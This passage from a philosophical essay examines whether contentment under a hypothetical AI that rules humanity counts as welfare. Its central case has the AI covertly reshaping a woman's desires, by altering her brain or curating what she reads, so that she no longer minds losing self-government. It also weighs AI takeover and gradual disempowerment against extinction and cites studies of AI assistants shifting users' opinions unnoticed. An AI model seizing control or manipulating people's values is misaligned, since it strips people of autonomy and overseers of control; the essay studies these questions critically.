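The AI could also deal with Marek's complaint by making him stop wanting to discover anything. He would still enjoy proofs but no longer mind who found them. In the shaped-wants variant, the AI does something like this to Ana. She used to want self-government for humans and work that other people needed, and now she wants neither. She sails, sings and writes as before, but no longer spends three hours a week worrying.

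People who can't change their situation usually suffer less once they stop minding it, so their contentment has some value. Whether it makes them better off overall may depend on how they became content.

### Three ways to stop minding

Suppose first that the AI leaves Ana's mind alone, as in the standard case, and that she gradually stops caring who governs. After a few years of reading about parliaments and arguing with the activist in her choir, she concludes that she really cared about fair treatment, which she already has. She has adjusted in an ordinary way, much like someone who moves to a colder country and takes up skiing.

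She could also reach the same point through resignation. Hoping for something that will never happen hurts, so she begins telling herself that parliaments only ever squabbled. She doesn't notice that she started to think this only after parliaments were gone for good.

Or the AI could deliberately change what she wants, either by altering her brain overnight or by spending years choosing what she reads and whom she meets.

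Her weeks could be identical after all three changes. In each case her wants have come to fit her options, so calling her preference adaptive doesn't tell us whether anything is wrong with it. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators dismiss such preferences altogether.

### The fox and the widows

Jon Elster brought the idea into modern philosophy with a fable. A starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, can't reach them, and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster used the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. They would have to say that the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. In the same way, the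 AI can't defend its rule by saying that Ana no longer wants humans to govern, if its rule is why she stopped wanting that.

That is an argument about what justifies a policy, and the fox may still be better off for having changed his mind. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster quotes, by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster was describing an unconscious process that relieves the pain of wanting something out of reach. His concept doesn't depend on whether the result is good for the person. A smoker stranded on an island without tobacco might come to believe that cigarettes always tasted foul. He reasons as badly as the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, but the change is probably good for him.

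Amartya Sen worried about people whose contentment hides real hardship. He cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers in Singur, near Calcutta, said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 per cent of widows said so, although Indian widows were generally in worse health than widowers. A government that relied on these answers would have sent doctors to the widowers instead of the widows.

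Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, describes malnourished women in a dry region of southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see it as something that could change. Nussbaum concludes that a just society can't just add up people's existing preferences, and that it needs an independent list of what people are entitled to. Some critics reply that such women were making the best of what they had and would have taken clean water as soon as anyone offered it, so they never preferred dirty water.

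These examples are convincing because a doctor can examine the widows and a chemist can test the water. Ana is healthy and well fed, so the only thing she could be overlooking is the loss of human control. Whether that loss is bad for her is disputed, and anyone who dismisses her contentment because she is deprived first has to show that she is deprived.

### Tests for discounting a preference

Elster judges a preference by how it formed. He doesn't object to people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics recommended. He quotes the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who thought the fox would have been a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes. By this standard, Ana's contentment is sound if she adjusts deliberately, but not if she resigns herself without noticing. Elster treats manipulation by other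 people as a separate matter, because the fox fools himself. But anyone who distrusts the fox's change of mind should distrust the altered Ana's at least as much, since she didn't choose it either and it suits the ruler who caused it.

Because people's motives are hard to observe, Elster also suggested a simpler test. If someone is free to have a thing and still doesn't want it, lack of access can't explain his indifference. Ana's husband passes because he was already indifferent to politics when he could vote. People who became indifferent after the takeover can't pass, because human government was no longer available to them. The test leaves open whether their indifference is a case of sour grapes.

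Informed-desire theorists ask whether a preference would survive information and reflection. The Ana who adjusted has already done much of this learning and reflecting, and she still doesn't mind who governs. The resigned Ana might start to mind again if a friend pointed out when her low opinion of parliaments began. The altered Ana is harder to judge. She could learn every fact about the takeover, including what the AI did to her, and sincerely approve of it all, but her approval would be unreliable because the AI may have changed the values behind it. If the theorist instead starts from Ana's values on the day before the alteration, Ana would probably reject the alteration, but the theorist then needs a reason to prefer those values to her current ones.

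The altered Ana fails L. W. Sumner's autonomy condition because the AI gave her no chance to reflect critically on what it was doing to her. She might have passed if she had asked the AI to take her worry away, as people ask doctors for help with anxiety, even if it had changed her brain in the same way.

Nussbaum judges a preference by what it is for. Political participation is on her list of central capabilities, so she would not accept contentment without it as proof that nothing is missing, however Ana became content. The philosopher Serene Khader uses a narrower test. She is suspicious of a preference if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up under better ones. This test covers a woman who eats last and least because she thinks she deserves no more, but probably not Ana, whose basic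 needs are mostly met.

| Test | Ana adjusts | Ana resigns herself | The AI alters her |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the preference formed (Elster) | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Information and reflection | Counts | Probably doesn't count | Depends on whose values do the reflecting |
| Autonomy (Sumner) | Counts | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count, unless she asked for it |
| Content (Nussbaum) | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
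| Content and conditions (Khader) | Probably counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |

In the standard case, before any of these changes, Ana still minds that humans have lost control. Her contentment with the rest of her life passes nearly every test, because she knows the facts and has had years to think about them. The tests therefore do little to show that a comfortable life without control is bad in general, but all except Khader's give some reason to doubt Ana's contentment after the changes.

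### Influence that people do not notice

Present AI systems can affect people's opinions without anyone noticing, though they can't rewrite anyone's values overnight. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) propose that a change of values is authentic only if the person can at least become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her deepest commitments. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people used a biased AI writing assistant to write posts about whether social media is good for society. The writers tended to adopt the assistant's view, and still leaned towards it when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

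An opinion about social media is far from a person's central values, and such a short experiment can't show what years of this influence would do. But Buijsman and colleagues also argue that altered values are harder to detect and repair than lost skills. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate knows this and can take lessons, but someone whose values have changed may resist getting the old ones back because part of her no longer wants them. The altered Ana would be an extreme case, since no part of her wants her old values back.

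In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They could not see whether anyone's values had changed, so they measured "value judgment distortion potential", which is present when users hand their moral judgments over to the AI. In severe cases users do this systematically, for example by telling Claude that they trust only its ethical guidance. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and mild ones in about 1 in 70. It adds that these users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was abusive, and usually accepted the answer, rather than being passively manipulated.

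The researchers found no conversation in that sample where a user's value judgments had demonstrably been distorted, but this is weak reassurance because their method could detect distortion only if the user recognised it within the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret. Someone whose values had changed completely would not regret the change, so the method would miss them. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, they rated those with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average. A ruler that used people's approval to check whether it was influencing them too much could easily conclude that it should influence them more.

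### In defence of adapting

If preferences were suspect whenever people adapted them to their options, almost all preferences would be suspect. A girl who grows up too short for professional basketball may come to love coaching instead. Most people love the food they grew up with and the kinds of work they had a chance to try. It would be absurd to say that none of this counts towards their welfare.

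The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. A preference normally gives a person some reason to act on it, even if she formed it because something else was unavailable. He distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person would endorse them on reflection. On this view, if Ana adjusts to the AI's rule and is glad that she did, she has good reason to get on with her book.

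One objection is that people who aim very low to avoid disappointment waste their lives, even if they approve of their own modesty. Bruckner isn't persuaded, but he accepts that he needs a better account of reflection. People can reflect and still endorse something irrational, and requiring them to know everything relevant about the alternatives would be too demanding. The shaped-wants variant raises a worse problem, because the AI also produced the altered Ana's endorsement. Bruckner's test works well for people who adapt on their own, but it can't detect manipulation thorough enough to shape the endorsement too.

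*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* tries to separate good cases of adaptation from bad ones. It argues that some adaptive preferences are irrational because people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. The resigned Ana could make this mistake with the word "free". She used to mean that nobody could overrule her, and now she means that nobody is interfering today. She still says freedom matters more to her than almost anything, and believes she has it. If she openly decided that freedom mattered less to her than she had thought, she would not be making this mistake.

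The article is a reply to Dale Dorsey, who doubts that a preference is ever bad because it is adaptive. The shaped-wants variant seems to support him. If the AI had instead made Ana's husband long for a parliament he could never have, it would have interfered with his mind at least as seriously, but the new longing wouldn't be adaptive, because it doesn't fit his options. Both cases are wrong because the AI chose what someone would care about.

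### Who could say that Ana is mistaken?

Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and other people often assume that they have merely adapted to misfortune. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the view that having a disability makes someone different but not, by itself, worse off, and warns against using adaptation to dismiss what disabled people say about their lives. Replying to two critics, Barnes (2016) stresses that they overlooked the special problems raised by knowledge about a marginalised group. People without a disability can easily mistake their fear of it for knowledge of what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* makes the related point that a definition of disability must not stipulate that disability is harmful, since that is what people are arguing about. Likewise, the definition of "adaptive preference" must not settle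 the dispute over Ana's case.

Barnes's warning applies well to people who are content in the standard case. Everyone judging their lives today has only ever lived under human governments and may fear losing them. If thousands of people in Ana's town said, after years of experience, that the AI's rule hadn't made their lives worse, it would be arrogant to reply that they must have fooled themselves.

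But people can know that they value their lives without knowing how those lives compare with other lives. Ana's grandchildren could report quite accurately that they are happy and love what they do. They would have much less authority on whether they would have been better off in a world run by people, just as the payroll clerk has little authority on whether he would be better off in their world.

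The warning applies less to the altered Ana. Her critics don't have to rely on the assumption that contentment like hers must be false, because they know that the AI produced it. Similarly, a court may disbelieve a witness if the defendant rewrote her memory, even though it should not disbelieve her for being poor.

It is less clear who the critics would be. Her husband knew her before and might notice the change, unless the AI altered him too. If it altered everyone, only the AI would know, and it presumably believes the change was good for them. Ana might find an old diary entry saying that if she ever stopped minding, someone must have done something to her. The diary would be good evidence of what happened, but it wouldn't prove that her earlier values were better. A woman of forty-four doesn't usually decide what to care about by consulting the diary she kept at fifteen. But she knows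 roughly how her values changed in the years between, and much of that change was her own doing.

Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes adaptive preferences that are a bad guide to a person's own wellbeing from those that are a bad guide only to what justice requires. This distinction offers a way to criticise the AI without calling Ana irrational. If her new preferences are of the second kind, she may be right that her life is going well, but her contentment would not be evidence that the AI was entitled to rule or alter her.

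### What the alteration is worth

Hedonists don't ask where contentment came from, and neither do theorists who count people's actual desires. By the hedonist's earlier calculation, Ana's week was worth 334 points. If she spends the three hours with friends instead of worrying, it is worth 361. If the AI also makes her enjoy writing as much as she would if scholars needed her book, it is worth 386, the same as in a world that people ran.

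Ana makes a similar gain when we sum her desires. She scored 27 in the standard case, after losing 13 points for her two unmet desires. Without those desires she scores 40. If the AI replaces them with equally strong desires that it can satisfy, perhaps for it to stay in power and for someone to look after her, she scores 53, again the same as in the human-run world. Her score would be even higher if the AI made the new desires stronger than the old ones. Parfit's addict benefits in the same way on this theory.

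An actual-desire theorist could object that Ana had not wanted anyone to tamper with her mind. If that desire had a strength of 8, it would raise her score before the alteration to 35 and lower her score afterwards from 40 to 32, leaving her slightly worse off. But she no longer has the desire, and a theorist who thinks people lose nothing when they drop old ambitions will find it hard to justify counting it. The theorist could make an exception for desires that somebody else removed, but Ana's wellbeing would then depend on the history of her desires as well as on whether she gets what she wants.

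The other theories count some loss, though most of them admit that she also gains.

| Theory | What Ana gains | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | A more pleasant week | Nothing |
| Actual desires | Two fewer frustrated desires | Nothing |
| Informed desires | Perhaps the same | The gain, if only her earlier values count |
| Objective lists | More pleasure | Autonomy, on lists that include it |
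| Perfectionism | Perhaps more energy for her projects | Part of her practical reason, since the AI set some of her aims |
| Capability approach | Relief from worry | The freedom to form her own view of what is good |
| Value fulfilment | Fewer values she fails to live by | Values that were her own |

For an objective-list theorist, changing Ana's wants does not make having no share in running society any less bad for her, if it was bad at all. She has also lost some of the autonomy she kept in the standard case. Nussbaum would also judge Ana's life to be worse than in the standard case, because the AI has now interfered with her practical reason in her private life too.

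Value-fulfilment theorists disagree more than the table shows. The AI gave Ana no evidence for changing her values, so on Raibley's theory she is now a worse example of an agent, even if she succeeds at everything she values. But a skilled enough AI could give her values that pass all of Tiberius's tests. Tiberius looks at fulfilment over a whole life, so she could still count the loss of what Ana cared about before, but she would struggle to say that anything is wrong with Ana's life after the change.

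Even people who think the alteration harmed Ana may hesitate to reverse it. If the AI restored her old values, she would again spend three hours a week worrying about something nobody can change, and she would know what had been done to her. A change can be bad for someone even if undoing it would also be bad for her.

The altered Ana now wants the same things as her husband, and they both score 40. Anyone who thinks her indifference is bad for her but his isn't bad for him must believe that a person's welfare depends on how her wants arose, as well as on what they are and whether they are satisfied. Someone who finds that hard to accept can conclude either that neither has lost anything or that he had been missing something all along.

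## Is such survival nearly as bad as extinction?

However much Ana has lost, she, her family and everyone else in her town are alive. People who call her world nearly as bad as extinction could mean that living under the AI is nearly as bad for her as dying, or that humanity's whole future under AI rule is worth hardly more than no future at all. Someone can believe the second claim and still think Ana has an excellent life.

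### What death would take from her

According to the deprivation account, which Thomas Nagel defended in 1970, death is bad for people because it takes good life from them. Epicurus had argued that death can't harm anyone because the dead aren't there to suffer it, but on the deprivation account, death can harm people without their being there to suffer it. If Ana dies tonight, she will never feel the loss, but she would otherwise have had perhaps forty more good years. By the same reasoning, death doesn't harm someone whose remaining years would all have been below the zero level.

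We can also use the account to measure how much the AI's rule harms her. Suppose the rest of her life would be worth 100 in an equally comfortable world run by people, and is worth 80 under the AI. She would lose 100 by dying and loses 20 under AI rule, so AI rule is a fifth as bad for her as death. It would be nearly as bad only if it brought her life close to the zero level.

Whether such survival is nearly as bad as extinction depends on which goods a theory counts and how it combines them. The table below scores five goods from 0 to 10 and combines the scores in four ways. The scores are invented, and a total of 0 is the zero level.

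| | Ana | Ana in a human-run world | Payroll clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Relationships | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Achievement | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| **Pleasure only (hedonism)** | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| **Sum of all five** | 30 | 40 | 26 |
| **Product of all five** | 2,560 | 31,752 | 3,600 |
| **Sum, but at most 2 if autonomy is below 3** | 2 | 40 | 26 |

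A hedonist counts only pleasure, so Ana loses 1 of her 9 points under AI rule, which makes it 11 per cent as bad for her as death. If an objective-list theorist adds up the scores, Ana loses 10 of her 40 points, or 25 per cent. The figure rises to 92 per cent if the theorist multiplies the scores instead, and to 95 per cent under the method that sets a minimum for autonomy.

Multiplying makes sense for goods that depend on one another. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, partly written with Fin Moorhouse) describes people who would have the best lives anyone has today if they didn't suffer from severe depression or chronic pain. Their wellbeing may instead be closer to an ordinary person's. Taking the minimum is stricter still, and resembles Nussbaum's view that other capabilities can't make up for a missing one, although she would call Ana's life deprived rather than almost worthless.

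### Why the low totals are hard to believe

Both low totals depend on giving Ana only 1 for autonomy. That is reasonable if autonomy means having a say in how people run the world. But she also chose her husband, her work and her friends, and if those choices count, she might deserve a 6. The minimum then doesn't apply, and her loss falls to 52 per cent on the product and about 13 per cent on the sum.

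Multiplication also gives odd results for other people. The clerk has no score below 4, yet his product is only 11 per cent of what Ana would have in a human-run world, because small gaps in several scores multiply into a huge one. One remedy is to take the fifth root of each product. The United Nations' Human Development Index similarly takes the cube root of the product of its scores for health, education and income. Taking the fifth root keeps the three lives in the same order but reduces Ana's loss to 40 per cent. So showing that the goods multiply isn't enough to show that her life is nearly as bad as death, because that depends on the distances between lives, which change with the scale.

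MacAskill and Moorhouse measure how much better one future is than another by comparing them with gambles, and the same method can be applied to a single life. If Ana's life is worth 8 per cent of the human-run one, she would be better off trading it for a 10 per cent chance of the human-run life and a 90 per cent chance of dying tonight. Hardly anyone would advise her to accept, even if she had only herself to think about. Some of their reluctance may be caution about gambling with a life. But many would surely also advise her to refuse if the chance of death were 50 per cent, and caution is less likely to fully explain that advice.

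Another problem with the minimum is that a life's value jumps at the threshold. If Ana's autonomy rose from just below 3 to exactly 3, her total would go from 2 to 32. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) builds an economic model in which welfare depends on people's rights and institutions as well as on what they consume. The model requires welfare to change continuously with these things, so it allows adding or multiplying but not a jump like Ana's.

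Someone who prefers to add could still bring Ana close to the zero level by claiming that a life needs, say, 28 points to be good at all. She would then be 2 points above that level, compared with 12 in the human-run world, so AI rule would be 83 per cent as bad as death. But the clerk, with 26 points, would be below it. It is hard to place the zero level just under Ana's score without implying that many people alive today would be better off dead.

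People who are less troubled by AI rule answer Sparrow's pet comparison by saying that a happy pet is better off than a dead one. This seems right as a claim about Ana. Owners put a dog down because it is in pain, not because it depends on them, and many people who depend heavily on others have lives well worth living. But the reply doesn't address the claim about humanity.

### If only unmet desires count

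One theory, antifrustrationism, gives a contented life a value of zero, but it does so for everyone. The German philosopher Christoph Fehige defended it in 1998. On this view, an unmet desire counts against a life, but a fulfilled desire adds nothing, because having a desire and fulfilling it is no better than never having had it. Fehige thinks people have a duty to satisfy existing people's preferences, but no duty to create new people with satisfied preferences.

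Ana lacks two of the eight things she wanted in the earlier list. Her desires for those two have strengths of 7 and 6, so she scores −13. In a human-run world she would get all eight and score 0, the same as someone who never existed.

Extinction can come out much worse than AI rule or slightly better, depending on how we count the desires that death cuts off. If everyone died tonight, Ana would not bring up her daughters, finish her book or get anything else on the list. If those desires count as unmet, she scores −53, and AI rule is about a quarter as bad for her. If death ends the desires, she scores 0, and extinction is better for her than AI rule. But extinction would then also be better than their present lives for the clerk and anyone else with a single unmet wish. Most people will take this as a reason to reject either antifrustrationism or that way of counting death.

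Antifrustrationism implies that, for people not yet born, no life can be better than never existing. A granddaughter of Ana's who got everything she wanted except one summer's sailing would have been slightly better off never existing. An antifrustrationist could therefore agree that a future under AI rule is no better than an empty one, but would say the same about the happiest democracy.

### Why writers on risk put the two together

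The people who compare such survival with human extinction mostly study existential risk. Bostrom (2013) defined existential risk as the risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out early or permanently lose most of its potential for a good future. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity could go extinct, civilisation could collapse and never recover, or humanity could survive in a permanent dystopia "with little or no value".

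Bostrom and Ord group permanent loss of control with extinction because both can permanently prevent the best futures. People can recover from a war or a famine, but nobody in Ana's world can take back control if the AI leads humanity into a bad future. But for Ord, a dystopia must also have very little value, and a defender of the AI will deny that this is true of Ana's town.

Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as saying he doesn't think only humans count. His definition leaves room for animals and for humanity's successors. So in Ana's world, an AI that cared about what is right might still realise some of the potential Ord has in mind, even though no human directed it.

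*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's work. As AI replaces that work, companies and governments will have less reason to look after people, and those that insist on human oversight will lose out to competitors. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but almost all economic activity serves the AIs' purposes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "an enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its chosen ends.

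That is very close to Ana's situation, and they support the verdict by citing Ord rather than by arguing that people like her live badly. Much of their case for calling disempowerment a catastrophe comes from the harsher outcome, which Ana's ruler will never allow, in which AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

The blog post *Existential risk is badly named* objects to using one term for both extinction and these other losses. It points out that most ethical views prioritize preventing extinction, but that how much to prioritize preventing a drastic loss of potential is a separate question.

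### The share of value lost

The deprivation account's fraction has a counterpart for humanity:

share of value lost = (best future − actual future) ÷ (best future − extinction)

Suppose that extinction is worth zero and that the value of any other future is the number of lives in it times their average welfare. If as many people live under the AI as would have lived in the best future, the population sizes cancel out and the shares are the same as Ana's. The shares change quickly if the AI gives people less room. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a civilisation from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies, and the last row of the table shows the result if the AI keeps humans in one of them.

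| Share of the possible population that lives | Pleasure only | Sum | Product | Sum with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11% | 25% | 92% | 95% |
| A tenth | 91.1% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| One 20-billionth | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

In the last row, the theories' results differ only from the eleventh decimal place. A hedonist who thinks Ana has lost almost nothing must still agree that humanity has lost almost everything, because nearly all the happy people who could have lived never will. The answer here depends on population ethics, the study of how to value futures with different numbers of people in them, and hardly at all on the choice of wellbeing theory.

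*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Bostrom's lowest estimate of humanity's potential, which is at least ten million billion lives of normal length, or over a million for everyone alive today. Such estimates depend on how much room people have, and this one assumes that a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years. An AI that looked after Earth for that long could preserve all of those lives, so by this estimate confinement to one planet would not reduce humanity's potential.

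A human government could lose just as much value as the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others. If they never leave the solar system, they too lose almost 100 per cent of the possible value. Anyone who uses the formula to condemn Ana's ruler must also condemn a parliament that votes to stay in the solar system. According to a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, such a low fraction doesn't mean the world is barren. Our own world, without all its pain and harm, might also be worth only a tiny fraction of the best future.

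MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a model in which the future's value is the product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, average 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. If self-government is one of the factors, Ana's future could lose most of its value even with people in every galaxy. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model doesn't allow negative factors, although people could easily create futures worse than nothing. If the scale included futures full of suffering, Ana's low score would be far from the worst possible, rather than close to it.

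### What to compare it with

Comparing the AI's rule with the best possible future may be unfair, because people left in charge might fall far short of it too. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define an existential catastrophe by the potential it destroys or by the loss of value people could have expected. Suppose a human-run future would achieve, on average, 10 per cent of humanity's potential, and a future run by the AI achieves 5 per cent. The AI's rule then loses 95 per cent of that potential but only half of the expected value.

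The figure also depends on who else might live in that space. MacAskill points out that anyone who calls an AI takeover bad in the long term must think the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. If Ana's ruler filled the other galaxies with digital minds whose lives went well, the future as a whole might lose very little value. In a supplement, MacAskill and Philip Trammell deny that a future without human control is generally worth about zero, and they think some people should work to make such futures better. But they count the typical takeover story, in which the AI creates nothing of value, as a near-total loss.

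Extinction may not be worth zero either. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these successors would on average achieve three-quarters of what humans would have, an AI that kept humans in one galaxy, left the rest empty and kept everyone else out would be about four times as bad as extinction.

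All these sums assume that a future twice as large is twice as good. Anyone who accepts this must prefer a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will find that fanatical and conclude that value has a ceiling. Suppose n trillion good lives are worth n/(n + 1), so that one trillion are worth half the maximum of 1. If the AI's world always holds a hundred billion people and each lives for a century, a thousand trillion people will have lived after a million years. Even if each life counts for only 5 per cent of a good one, as it does with the minimum for autonomy, their total value is 98 per cent of the maximum.

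On all four rules, a long enough future under the AI loses almost nothing if value has a low ceiling, but confinement to a single galaxy loses almost everything if there is no ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a ceiling makes it so easy to do well, because if good things have a ceiling and bad things don't, a tiny proportion of suffering can remove most of the value of a very large future.

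### People who would never be born

One can also deny that empty galaxies are a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson favoured making existing people happy but was neutral about creating more happy people. If merely possible people don't count, extinction is bad only because people who are alive suffer and die early. The theory of wellbeing then matters a great deal again, and AI rule is 11, 25, 92 or 95 per cent as bad as a catastrophe that kills everyone now, depending on how we combine the scores.

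Those figures compare Ana with someone equally comfortable in a human-run world, but few people have ever been that comfortable. Many people today live more like the clerk, or worse. He would be better off in Ana's world according to hedonism and the sum, but not according to the other two rules. A hedonist who counts only existing people could therefore regard the AI's arrival as one of the best things ever to happen.

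This is more complicated for later generations because, as Parfit pointed out, any large change in how people live soon changes who is born. A child conceived a month later would have been a different child. Ana's great-grandchildren would probably not exist if humans had stayed in charge. As long as their lives are worth living, the AI has not made them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and on a strict version of Narveson's view, they have no complaint.

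More strangely, the same view implies that AI rule could be worse than extinction if humanity dies out gently. Suppose everyone agreed to have no more children and lived out a comfortable life under human government. Nobody would die early, so extinction would harm people only through the kind of discouragement Scheffler described. On most theories, AI rule would make each living person's life worse in some way. Whether Ana's world is nearly as bad as extinction therefore depends partly on how extinction happens.

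Critical-level views most directly support the claim that Ana's world could be as bad as no world. On these views, adding a person improves the world only if her welfare is above some positive level. A life between zero and that level is good for the person who lives it but makes the world worse. If the level is 25 on the summed scale, each life like Ana's adds 5 points and each life in the human-run world adds 15, so with equal populations AI rule loses 67 per cent of the value. If the level is 35, each life like Ana's subtracts 5 points, so the AI's future is worse than extinction and gets worse as more people live in it, even though they are all glad to be alive. But the clerk's life subtracts 9 points, so anyone who sets the level this high has to regret the present world even more than Ana's.

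### What people say about extinction

Parfit proposed a test of whether someone counts the loss of humanity's future as part of what makes extinction bad. In the version that Schubert and colleagues used, people compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. People who care mainly about the victims should see a bigger difference between the first two, while those who care mainly about the future should see a bigger one between the last two, because survivors of the second could rebuild.

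The researchers put this question to 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, these proportions thought that the step to extinction was the bigger one:

| Version of the question | UK | US | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
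| It sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | – |
| A reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors go on to a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Most people apparently thought first of the people who would die. Some changed their answer when reminded that humanity could have a long future, and many more did when told that this future would be very good. This fits the formula, in which the loss from extinction grows with both the number of future lives and their quality.

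*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer surveys from 2022 to 2024. Between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in the United States and China said that extinction within a century would be bad, and 21 to 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad. Their strongest reasons included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who died. On average, they thought a painless extinction would be bad, though less bad than a painful one. Many people therefore seem to reject the view that extinction is bad only for its victims.

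Neither team asked how a future like Ana's compares with extinction, but the utopia in the 2019 study comes close to such a future. It had no wars, crime or depression, and people were much happier than they are today. Participants weren't told who governed, but they read that this future was better than today's world "in every conceivable way", so those who care about self-government may have assumed that people still had it.
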